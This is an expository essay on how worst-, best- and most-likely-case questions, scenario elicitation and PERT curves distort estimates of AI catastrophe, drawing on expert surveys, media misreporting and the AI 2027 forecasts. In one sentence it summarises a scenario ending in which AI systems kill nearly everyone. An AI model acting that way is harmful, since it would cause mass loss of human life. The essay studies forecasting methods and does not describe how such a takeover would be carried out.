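# Whether worst-case, best-case and most-likely questions distort estimates of AI catastrophe

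## Three-point and scenario questions, and how AI risk numbers are made

Survey researchers and forecasters often use two formats to elicit people's beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence. Elicitation means getting a person's beliefs about something uncertain into numbers. In three-point elicitation, they ask for a worst case, a best case and a most likely case. In scenario elicitation, they describe a slow, a moderate and a rapid future and ask people to forecast from each, or to say how probable each one is. Project planners have used three-point questions for decades. *Project schedule risk analysis* (Hulett, 2000) describes how planners using the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) of the 1950s gave each task an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration.

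Many AI researchers think AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, an outcome that a building schedule doesn't have to account for. Most of them put the chance well below one half. Does asking for a worst, a best and a most likely case change the resulting probability of AI catastrophe? Here, "AI catastrophe" covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and mass death caused by AI. Surveys define it differently, so an estimate means little without its definition.

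### Distributions, fractiles, tails and calibration

Suppose the drive to an airport takes 30 minutes in light traffic. Most days it takes a little longer, and occasionally an accident closes a lane. A probability distribution gives the possible travel times and how probable each is. A fractile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The Federal Highway Administration describes an index that compares one fractile, the 95th percentile of travel time, with the time in light traffic. If the index is 1.5, a driver needs to allow 45 minutes for this trip, 50% more than in light traffic, to have a 95% chance of arriving on time.

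One trip in twenty still takes longer than 45 minutes. The fractile marks where this tail begins but not how far it extends, so a trip in the tail could take 50 minutes or three hours. An average hides the tail too. *Travel Time Reliability Measures* criticizes simple averages for leaving out the few bad days that travellers remember.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A driver who is "95% sure" of arriving within 45 minutes is well calibrated if about 95 out of 100 such statements come true, which a daily commuter can check in a few months. For rare events the check is close to hopeless, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor calculate in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities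 spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. To have a 95% chance of the better forecaster scoring better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. For a general floor $\varepsilon$, these numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$ and $1/\varepsilon^6$.

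If a question's format raised travel-time forecasts tenfold, somebody would notice within weeks. The same increase in a small extinction probability would not show up in anyone's track record, so researchers have to study the format itself to learn whether it distorts the answer.

### What the three parts can be about

"Worst, best and most likely" can refer to different things. In the loosest version, people describe an outcome, such as the worst that AI could do by 2050, without giving its probability. One person may take "worst case" to mean a bad result with a one-in-twenty chance, and another may take it to mean the worst thing physically possible. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give different answers, and nobody can recover a probability from either answer.

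Questions about dates usually avoid that problem because the researcher fixes the probabilities. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, some respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. But whether an early date is a worst case or a best case depends on whether early arrival is dangerous, so an analyst who turns a spread of dates into a level of risk has added a view about that.

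A third version puts the range around a probability. For example, a forecaster might say the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.1% and at most 20%, with a best guess of 2%. This format is easy to misread. Suppose the forecaster gives 30% credence to the low figure, 50% to the middle one and 20% to the high one. The overall chance is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 5%. Quoting only the best guess understates that chance by more than half. AI as Normal Technology argues that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, while the median (2% here) may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a true belief. But the mean is the right figure for a decision that depends on how often the event happens.

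When a question describes a scenario, the forecast is conditional on that scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The overall chance depends as much on the probability of each scenario as on these forecasts. If these were the only two possible scenarios, a 20% chance of rapid progress would give an overall chance of 3.6%, and a 60% chance would give 6.8%. Scenario probabilities are easy to get wrong. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario, when it was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to pick that scenario in 2030. The Institute reworded the figure after criticism.

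### From a question to a headline

The best-known number in this area, 5%, went through several steps between the survey question and the newspapers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question asked for the probability directly, without a best or most likely case, but a three-point answer would go through the same steps.

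The wording combines two outcomes, human extinction and survival without power. Two researchers may both answer 5% when one is thinking mainly of extinction and the other mainly of survival without power. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and cites some evidence that the share is low. Anyone who shortens the phrase to "extinction" therefore overstates the probability that respondents gave to the most extreme outcome.

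People who mean "almost never" may write a small whole percentage because they are answering on a percentage scale. In one experiment, researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had them complete the phrase "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that somebody whose real guess is 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see how they would reach 5%. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but a weaker one to the concern that a percentage scale leads people to think in whole percents from the start. The experiment hasn't been repeated on AI researchers.

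Each person answers the extinction question with a single probability, so there is no curve to fit. Questions about dates require a curve, as would a question about worst, best and most likely cases if it were meant to yield a full distribution. Hanea, who studies elicitation at the University of Melbourne, notes that experts usually supply three percentiles and the analyst builds the distribution from them. The analyst therefore largely determines the probabilities outside the range of the experts' answers. If the curve stops at the stated worst case, anything worse gets a probability of zero.

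A fitted curve can be wrong even between the outermost answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the gamma curves that earlier analysts had fitted to the ESPAI date answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability, $\sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $\hat p_i$ the fitted one. This measure penalizes a gap of 0.05 near certainty no more than the same gap near even odds. In the bad fits, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski also found that these errors hardly changed the pooled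 result, because most fits were acceptable. The errors would matter more to anyone who used a single expert's curve.

The choice of pooling method matters far more. The 1,321 answers to the extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five hypothetical answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% have the same median and mean. If the highest answer rises from 55% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.2% but the median stays at 5%, because it doesn't depend on how far above it the higher answers are. The mean, however, barely reflects differences between very small estimates. In an example from Adamczewski, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller. A geometric mean of the odds would give about 3.2% and 1.0%.

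Some evidence favours medians. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That result comes from short-run questions whose answers are now known. The Institute found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the result can't settle which way of pooling forecasts is better for extinction questions.

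Some news reports then misstated the survey's results. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% median an "average estimate", though the mean was about three times as high. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely varying estimates as a single chance, and attached it to AI that becomes uncontrollable. The survey had a separate question about loss of control, with a median answer of 10%. Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) said almost 58% of researchers put the threat at "about 5%". In the survey, 58% gave *at least* 5% to extremely bad outcomes, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept "or greater"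 in its headline.

Scholars also report forecasts selectively. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked two very similar questions about full automation. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when they asked about tasks and 2116 when they asked about occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

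### Two rival expectations

Asking for worst-case, best-case and most-likely outcomes could plausibly raise estimates of the probability of catastrophe through one mechanism or lower them through another.

Asking for the most likely outcome hides less likely ones. An outcome with a 5% chance, or even a 30% chance, is seldom the most likely, so an honest answer leaves it out, and a reader who plans around that answer treats the chance as zero. Hulett gives an example from scheduling, in which five tasks done in sequence have planned durations that add up to 17 days. When he lets each duration vary between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates, the chance of finishing within 17 days is 5% and the average is 21 days. With three such chains running in parallel, all of which have to finish, the average rises to 24 days and almost none of the 5,000 simulated runs finish within 17. Planners make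 the same error with AI when they treat a plausible figure for each part as a forecast of the whole, though the parallel is loose because delays add up, while extinction either happens or doesn't.

The other possibility is that the format inflates estimates of catastrophe. Asking for a worst case brings catastrophe to mind, and listing it beside two other cases may suggest that it deserves a comparable share of the probability. Critics of ESPAI have raised related objections. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objects that the questions specify no mechanism. Both were criticizing direct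 questions, and neither measured an effect. AI as Normal Technology gives other reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and a forecaster who says 0% faces an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if the event occurs. These pressures would exist under any format, so they aren't evidence about this one.

The three-case format could both hide and inflate the risk of catastrophe. An expert who believes the chance is 10% may give a most likely case without catastrophe and still report the 10% if asked, so the format can hide the risk without changing anyone's belief. It inflates the risk if answering the questions raises the 10% itself. A clean test would randomly split forecasters into two groups, ask one directly for the probability of catastrophe, and ask the other for the three cases first and then the probability.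 No known study has done this for AI catastrophe, so the evidence has to come from experiments in other fields and from AI surveys that use parts of the format.

In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance equals 800,000, though both percentages sound small. AI as Normal Technology concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. Grace answers, in the AI Impacts FAQ, that every policy on AI is already a bet on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. Grace's case is much weaker if the question format alone can move an estimate a hundredfold, but a policymaker can allow for a shift of a few percentage points. An official who receives a worst case with no probability attached is worse off than either side assumes, because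 the official then has to make up the number.

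## What a "most likely" answer leaves out

In ordinary speech, "most likely" means roughly "what I expect". Statisticians use it more narrowly to mean the mode, the value that comes up most often, which can be far from the median and the mean. Suppose that out of ten drives to the airport, three take 30 minutes and the others take 32, 34, 36, 38, 40, 50 and 120 minutes. The mode is 30 minutes. The median is 35 minutes, with five drives below it and five above, and the mean is 44 minutes.

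### Mode, median and mean of a lopsided belief

For a continuous quantity $X$ with probability density $f(x)$, the mode is the $x$ at which $f$ is highest. The median is the value $m$ for which $P(X \le m) = 1/2$, and the mean is $\int x f(x)\,dx$. The three are equal on a symmetric bell curve but differ when one side of the curve stretches further than the other. Beliefs about small chances tend to have that shape, because a guess of 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by up to 99.

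An expert can be unsure of a probability when it depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers. Suppose one expert's belief about the chance of AI catastrophe is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the chance follows a bell curve. The median is 1% and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.5, so about two thirds of the belief lies within a factor of 4.5 of 1%, between 0.22% and 4.5%. With $\mu = \ln 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, the three summaries are

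$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2} \approx 0.1\%, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu} = 1\%, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} \approx 3.1\%.$$

The mean is about 29 times the mode, and an expert who answers "most likely 0.1%" is 93% sure that the true figure is higher. The gap between the mean and the mode depends heavily on how unsure the expert is. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the mode would be 0.78% and the mean 1.13%, so it would matter little which one the expert reported.

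A lognormal curve can't quite represent a belief about a probability, because it puts about one chance in a thousand on values above 100%. This makes little difference here. A similar curve that stays between 0% and 100%, with the same median and the same spread in the logarithm of the odds, has a mode of about 0.1% and a mean of about 2.6%.

The mode also depends on the scale in which the expert thinks. The lognormal density contains a factor $1/x$, which pulls its peak towards zero. If the expert thinks in orders of magnitude, the relevant density is that of $\ln X$, which has no such factor and peaks at the logarithm of 1%. Two experts with the same belief could therefore give different answers to the same question, "0.1%" from the one who thinks in percentage points and "1%" from the one who thinks in factors of ten. The median doesn't have this problem, because half the probability lies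 below 1% on either scale.

For a single event, the probability to use is the mean. If $p$ is the unknown chance and $f(p)$ the expert's belief about it, the rule of total probability gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p)\, dp,$$

which is the definition of the mean. Imagine 10,000 worlds that all fit what the expert knows, in which the chance of catastrophe varies as the belief describes. Roughly 300 of them end in catastrophe. Only about 20 of those are in the safer half of the worlds, and the most dangerous tenth accounts for well over half of them. Someone who sold insurance against catastrophe in all these worlds at the modal price of 0.1% would collect enough to pay for ten.

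The mean depends most on the part of the belief the expert knows least about. Few people could say whether their log standard deviation is 1.5 or 2, yet moving from 1.5 to 2 roughly doubles the mean and leaves the median at 1%. The mean is the right figure for the decision but also the hardest to state reliably, so an expert may give a typical value instead.

### Two people with the same three answers

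People often answer with outcomes instead of numbers, which leaves out even more information. Suppose Ana gives extinction a 1% chance, a good future 84% and a superb one 15%. Ben gives the same outcomes 40%, 45% and 15%. An interviewer asks both for the worst, best and most likely outcomes of AI.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of a good future | 84% | 45% |
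| Chance of a superb future | 15% | 15% |
| Worst case | extinction | extinction |
| Best case | superb | superb |
| Most likely case | good | good |

Ana and Ben both answered honestly and gave identical answers, though Ben thinks extinction is forty times as likely as Ana does. When these are the three possible outcomes and "good" is the most likely, the chance of extinction could be anything from just above zero to just under 50%. No statistical method can narrow that range, because the answers don't contain the necessary information.

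Asking for the median outcome wouldn't help, because if the interviewer ranks the outcomes from worst to best, the median is "good" for both people. Calculating a mean would require assigning a numerical value to each outcome.

Ben's most likely outcome also depends on how finely the interviewer divides the futures. Suppose the interviewer splits his good future into one with widespread employment, at 25%, and one without it, at 20%. Extinction, still at 40%, is now his most likely outcome, even though he hasn't changed his mind about anything. This arithmetic effect is separate from any psychological effect that longer lists might have on the probabilities people give.

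### Beliefs with two peaks

The lognormal expert's beliefs have one peak and a long tail, but other experts' beliefs have two peaks, usually because the risk depends heavily on one open question. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is about 1% if today's safety methods also work on much stronger systems and about 60% if they don't, and thinks the two equally likely. The mean, 30.5%, is the correct chance of catastrophe for a decision made now, before anyone knows the answer, even though the expert doesn't regard it as right in either case. The "most likely" figure is useless here because shifting the weights from 51:49 to 49:51 moves it from 1% to 60%, while the mean moves only from 29.9% to 31.1%.

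A central value can mislead in another way when the forecast is a date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives between 2028 and 2031, and a 60% chance that the current approach stalls and AI arrives between 2060 and 2089, with each probability spread evenly over its range. The mean date is about 2057, when the forecaster expects no arrival. A government that planned for 2057 would be decades late if AI arrived by 2031, and early if the current approach stalled.

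The forecaster's most likely years are 2028 to 2031, at 10% each, compared with 2% for each of the later years. Because those four years total only 40%, the forecaster thinks a late arrival is more probable than an early one, and the median date is the end of 2064. Anyone who takes "most likely around 2030" to mean "probably by around 2030" will conclude the opposite of what the forecaster believes.

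### Quantities with heavy tails

Some statisticians object to any single forecast of a quantity with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make this argument about pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. In such a tail, the chance of exceeding a size $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. At $\alpha = 1$, doubling the size halves the chance of exceeding it, so each successive doubling adds the same amount to the mean. The mean is therefore infinite, and a sample average does not converge to any finite value.

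Even where a mean exists, there may be too little data to estimate it. Taleb and colleagues estimate that when a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, with $\alpha$ about 1.13, it takes $10^{14}$ observations to make the average as reliable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve. They would treat anything with $\alpha$ up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo repeats that threshold in the review *Forecasting* (2020), where he lists earthquakes, floods, financial markets and wars among the quantities with heavy tails. For deaths in past pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb had estimated an $\alpha$ below 1. The mean can't be infinite, since a pandemic can't kill more people than there are, but the estimate implies that the average of past pandemics is a poor guide to the next one.

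The same paper gives a milder case, a lognormal distribution in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. These figures imply a log standard deviation of about 2 and a mode, the most likely value, of less than 1% of the mean. Taleb and colleagues conclude that planners should study the tail directly, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones.

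This applies fully to questions about the size of the harm from an AI catastrophe, such as how many people AI will kill this century. It applies less to yes-or-no questions, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Taleb and colleagues accept that forecasters can sometimes estimate the chance of passing a threshold, but consider such estimates nearly useless for managing risk, since the loss beyond the threshold can vary enormously. That criticism is fair for a question about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, where the toll could be one billion or eight billion. But the loss from extinction hardly varies, so its probability is most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

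Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), who were on the other side of the pandemic dispute, reply in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that serious modellers never sum up a skewed distribution with a point estimate. They are defending the modellers, but they concede that a single number is inadequate. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He agrees with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless, and adds that forecasting whole distributions is really hard.

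"Close to useless" seems too strong for the pandemic itself. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* compared 22 forecasting models and found the best of them quite accurate. About half had a median bias under 10%, and more than half were typically precise to within a factor of two. A hospital manager ordering oxygen can use a forecast like that, because an error of 30% does moderate harm and next week's order can correct it. The models' uncertainty estimates were much worse, and 16 of the 22 failed the study's calibration test, mostly through overconfidence.

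The best central value to use depends on how bad errors of different sizes are. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the median minimizes the expected size of the error. The mode is best only when a near miss is as bad as a large one. It's hard to think of a decision about catastrophe that works like that. If the risk is 3%, a government that prepares for 0.1% has made a much worse mistake than one that prepares for 2.5%, but a scoring rule that favors the mode treats the two errors as equal.

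### The date of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast built around a most likely value, is a story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. In one of its two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. The introduction calls the scenario the team's "best guess", which could mean a mode, a median or neither.

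The scenario's date began as the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. When the team started its first draft in January 2024, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By February 2025, two months before publication, it had moved to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031 when the scenario came out. The team still kept the story in 2027. On launch day, another co-author, Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal (most likely) prediction and that changing it would have been annoying.

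Alexander also suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four fifths of the futures the team considered possible. That fits with 2027 being the most likely year. AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades, so forecasts of its date have a long late tail, and the most likely year comes before the median. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the whole team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. For Lifland, that was about four years before the median.

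Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note near the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the team's medians were "somewhat longer". A second confusion followed around the turn of the year, when the project published a new forecasting model and several newspapers reported that the experts had postponed the end of humanity. The project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old mode with the output of the new model at median settings. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

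The publications had the direction right, since Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. But measuring the delay from 2027 instead of 2028 overstates it by a year. The team is partly to blame, and admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. According to a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team wrote to each publication, and the one that replied denied any error.

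A most likely story can also be too normal. Lifland told AXRP that this happens when writers pick the most likely event at every step. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month of something "super crazy". Such an event is unlikely in any given month, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month never includes one. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.97^{36}$, or about 67%. The uneventful story is therefore probably wrong, even though it is more probable than any other single story. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more shocks, but expected critics to attack any particular one as far-fetched, and each one would indeed be unlikely.

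During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, towards the original date. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

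*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, contains a much larger change. All its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

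The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this means AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the true figure may be less surprising. If the speedup due to AI is near 1.7-fold, no "most likely" answer in August would have included the event that mattered most for the forecast.

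The update also removes the old ambiguity for one milestone, the superhuman researcher. More than half of the probability is now on 2027, so that year contains both the mode and the median. For AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, an author at the 35% end of the range still has a median after 2027, even if 2027 is the most likely year. The update's full title says it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, which doesn't show this difference.

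None of these dates gives the chance of catastrophe, but the scenario's two endings are relevant to it. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, understood the team to think the ending in which humanity dies was the more likely one. Lifland said they wrote the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. That worry is justified, because someone who puts extinction at 55% will name it as the most likely outcome, and a reader who hears only that won't learn about the other 45%. So although a "most likely" question usually hides the danger, it exaggerates it when the person answering thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

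## The PERT formula and the probability it gives to the worst case

Analysts often fit a PERT curve to a worst, a best and a most likely value to turn them into probabilities. The method comes from the US Navy's Polaris missile programme. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes how a team of Navy staff, management consultants and Lockheed engineers set out to track a programme with perhaps more than 5,000 events. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) then published the method in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. Much of the work was new, so the team had few past projects to learn from. The team turned the engineers' three estimates for each task into an average and a measure of spread.

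### The formulas and their assumptions

With $a$ for the minimum, $m$ for the most likely value and $b$ for the maximum, the PERT formulas are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{b - a}{6}.$$

A task that takes 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst has a mean of 7 weeks and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Modern software also draws a full curve from the same answers, with density

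$$f(x) \propto (x-a)^{\alpha-1}(b-x)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + 4\,\frac{m-a}{b-a}, \qquad \beta = 1 + 4\,\frac{b-m}{b-a}.$$

This is a beta curve, which belongs to a family of curves that start and stop at fixed limits.

The engineer supplies three numbers, and the Navy team assumed everything else. It took the standard deviation from a rough rule that a distribution with one peak is about six standard deviations wide. It chose the beta curve by "intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". Finding the exact mean of that curve meant solving a cubic equation for each task, so the team used a straight-line approximation, which gives the formula above. The approximation is close when the most likely value is well inside the range. If that value is a quarter of the way from the minimum to the maximum, the exact mean is 32.3% of the way and the formula gives 33.3%. The approximation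 is worse if the most likely value equals the minimum, where the exact mean is 20.5% of the way and the formula gives 16.7%.

The team also chose the weight of four by judgement. This weight puts the estimate a third of the way from the most likely value to the middle of the range. The team considered a quarter, a half and a tenth, thought a third seemed reasonable, and planned to leave the weight adjustable in its computer program.

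Analysts kept asking where the distribution came from. Clark (1962), a co-author of the 1959 paper, replied in a short letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*. According to *Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Hypothetical Performance Time Distributions* (Rodgers, 1965), Clark said he had no information on how task times are distributed and didn't suggest that the beta or any other curve was appropriate.

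The formulas don't fully agree either. Hahn and López Martín (2015), in *Robust project management with the tilted beta distribution*, explain when each is exact. The modern curve always has the stated mean, but a lopsided one has the stated standard deviation only if the most likely value is about 15% or 85% of the way along the range.

### A future scored from 0 to 100

Suppose a researcher asks people to score the future of humanity from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best future they can imagine). One person answers 0 for the worst case, 100 for the best and 70 for the most likely. The PERT curve then has $\alpha = 3.8$ and $\beta = 2.2$, with a mean of 63.3. The curve gives a score below 5 a probability of about 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000.

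Some analysts instead use a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value and then falls in another to the maximum. With the same three answers, its probability below 5 is the area of a small triangle, $5^2/(100 \times 70)$, or 0.36%, which is about fifty times the PERT figure.

Other curves make the results vary even more. The Navy's original beta curve, with a standard deviation of exactly a sixth of the range, has a thinner tail than the modern one. *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models in Bayesian benchmark dose* (2024) describes, for use in toxicology, a "modified PERT" curve that replaces the 4 in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with an adjustable weight. As the weight approaches zero, the curve becomes flat.

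| Curve fitted to 0, 70 and 100 | Chance of a score below 5 | Chance of a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy's 1958 beta curve | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 190 million |
| PERT | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 6.6 million |
| Modified PERT, weight 2 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Triangular | 1 in 280 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Flat | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |

None of these figures depends on how likely the person thinks extinction is. Ana and Ben, who gave extinction a 1% and a 40% chance, would both answer 0 for the worst case, 100 for the best and 70 for the most likely if they scored a good future at 70. The PERT probability of a score below 5 would then be the same for both, about 1/150 of the chance Ana gave extinction and 1/6,000 of the chance Ben gave it.

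The most likely value affects the probability PERT gives to the worst outcomes, though an analyst shouldn't infer much about extinction from it. If the person answers 50 instead of 70, the probability of a value below 5 rises to 0.12%. If they answer 90, it falls to 0.0002%. PERT therefore gives almost no probability to the worst outcomes when someone thinks AI will probably go extremely well but might kill everyone.

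### Why the curve can't hold a lump of probability

In this example, the density is proportional to $x^{2.8}(100-x)^{1.2}$, so it is zero at $x = 0$, which represents extinction. Any PERT density is zero at its minimum if the most likely value is above that minimum. Near the minimum in this example, the probability of a value below $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{3.8}$, so halving $x$ divides the probability by about 14. With the triangular distribution, halving $x$ divides it by four.

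A score of exactly 0 has zero probability on every curve in the table, even the flat one, because a single point has no width and so no area above it. This doesn't matter for task times, since nobody cares whether a task takes exactly 14 weeks. But extinction is a single outcome, and a person can give it a 1% or a 40% chance. Representing that belief takes a lump of probability at 0 and a curve for the futures in which humanity survives:

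$$P(X \le x) = p + (1-p)\,F(x) \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 100,$$

where $p$ is the probability of extinction and $F$ is the curve for the other futures, expressed as the probability of a score up to $x$. If $F$ is the PERT curve above, Ana's mean score is 62.7 and Ben's is 38. The ordinary PERT formula gives 63.3 for both.

The analyst can't calculate $p$ from the three answers and has to ask for it. The Navy team saw this problem with research tasks that might fail outright. It suggested, as an alternative worth serious consideration, asking how long such a task would take if it succeeded and, separately, how likely it was to succeed, which the three-answer formula doesn't include.

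Hahn and López Martín fatten the tail differently, by mixing the beta curve with a sloping straight line. If the line has 20% of the weight and is highest at the bottom of the scale, the probability of a score below 5 rises to about 2%. They want an independent risk manager to choose the slope, partly to correct for project managers' optimism. That may work well for a construction schedule, but for extinction, nearly all of the reported tail probability would come from the risk manager rather than the expert.

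### The mean can exaggerate the harm

The PERT curve makes the worst outcome look nearly impossible, but the PERT mean can greatly overstate the expected harm. Suppose Ana estimates the share of humanity that AI will kill this century. She gives extinction a 1% chance and expects no deaths otherwise, so her minimum and most likely values are both 0 and her maximum is 100%. Her true average is 1%, or 80 million people, but the PERT mean is 100/6, or 16.7%, which is 1.3 billion people.

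The formula always gives the maximum a sixth of the weight, whether the person thinks it has a 40% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. If Ben answers the same question, his own average is 40%, and the formula again gives 16.7%. With these answers, the formula overstates the expected deaths for anyone who puts the chance of extinction below one in six and understates them for anyone who puts it higher.

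The curve fitted to Ana's answers gives a 3% chance that AI kills more than half of humanity, almost all of it from disasters that leave survivors, which she thinks won't happen. It gives only a one in 3.2 million chance that more than 95% of people die. Reporting the curve's mean would therefore overstate Ana's expected deaths 17-fold, and reporting its tail would understate her chance of extinction about 30,000-fold.

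### Tests of accuracy

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, measured how large such errors can be. They tested each approximation on 78 beta distributions whose exact means and variances they could calculate (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). They used perfectly accurate inputs, so any error came from the approximation itself.

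| Method | Average error in the mean | Average error in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| PERT formulas | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangular, with absolute limits | 95.5% | 1,040% |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 0.02% | 0.46% |

The extended Pearson-Tukey approximation also uses three points: the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile, with weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. It doesn't require the most likely value or the absolute limits.

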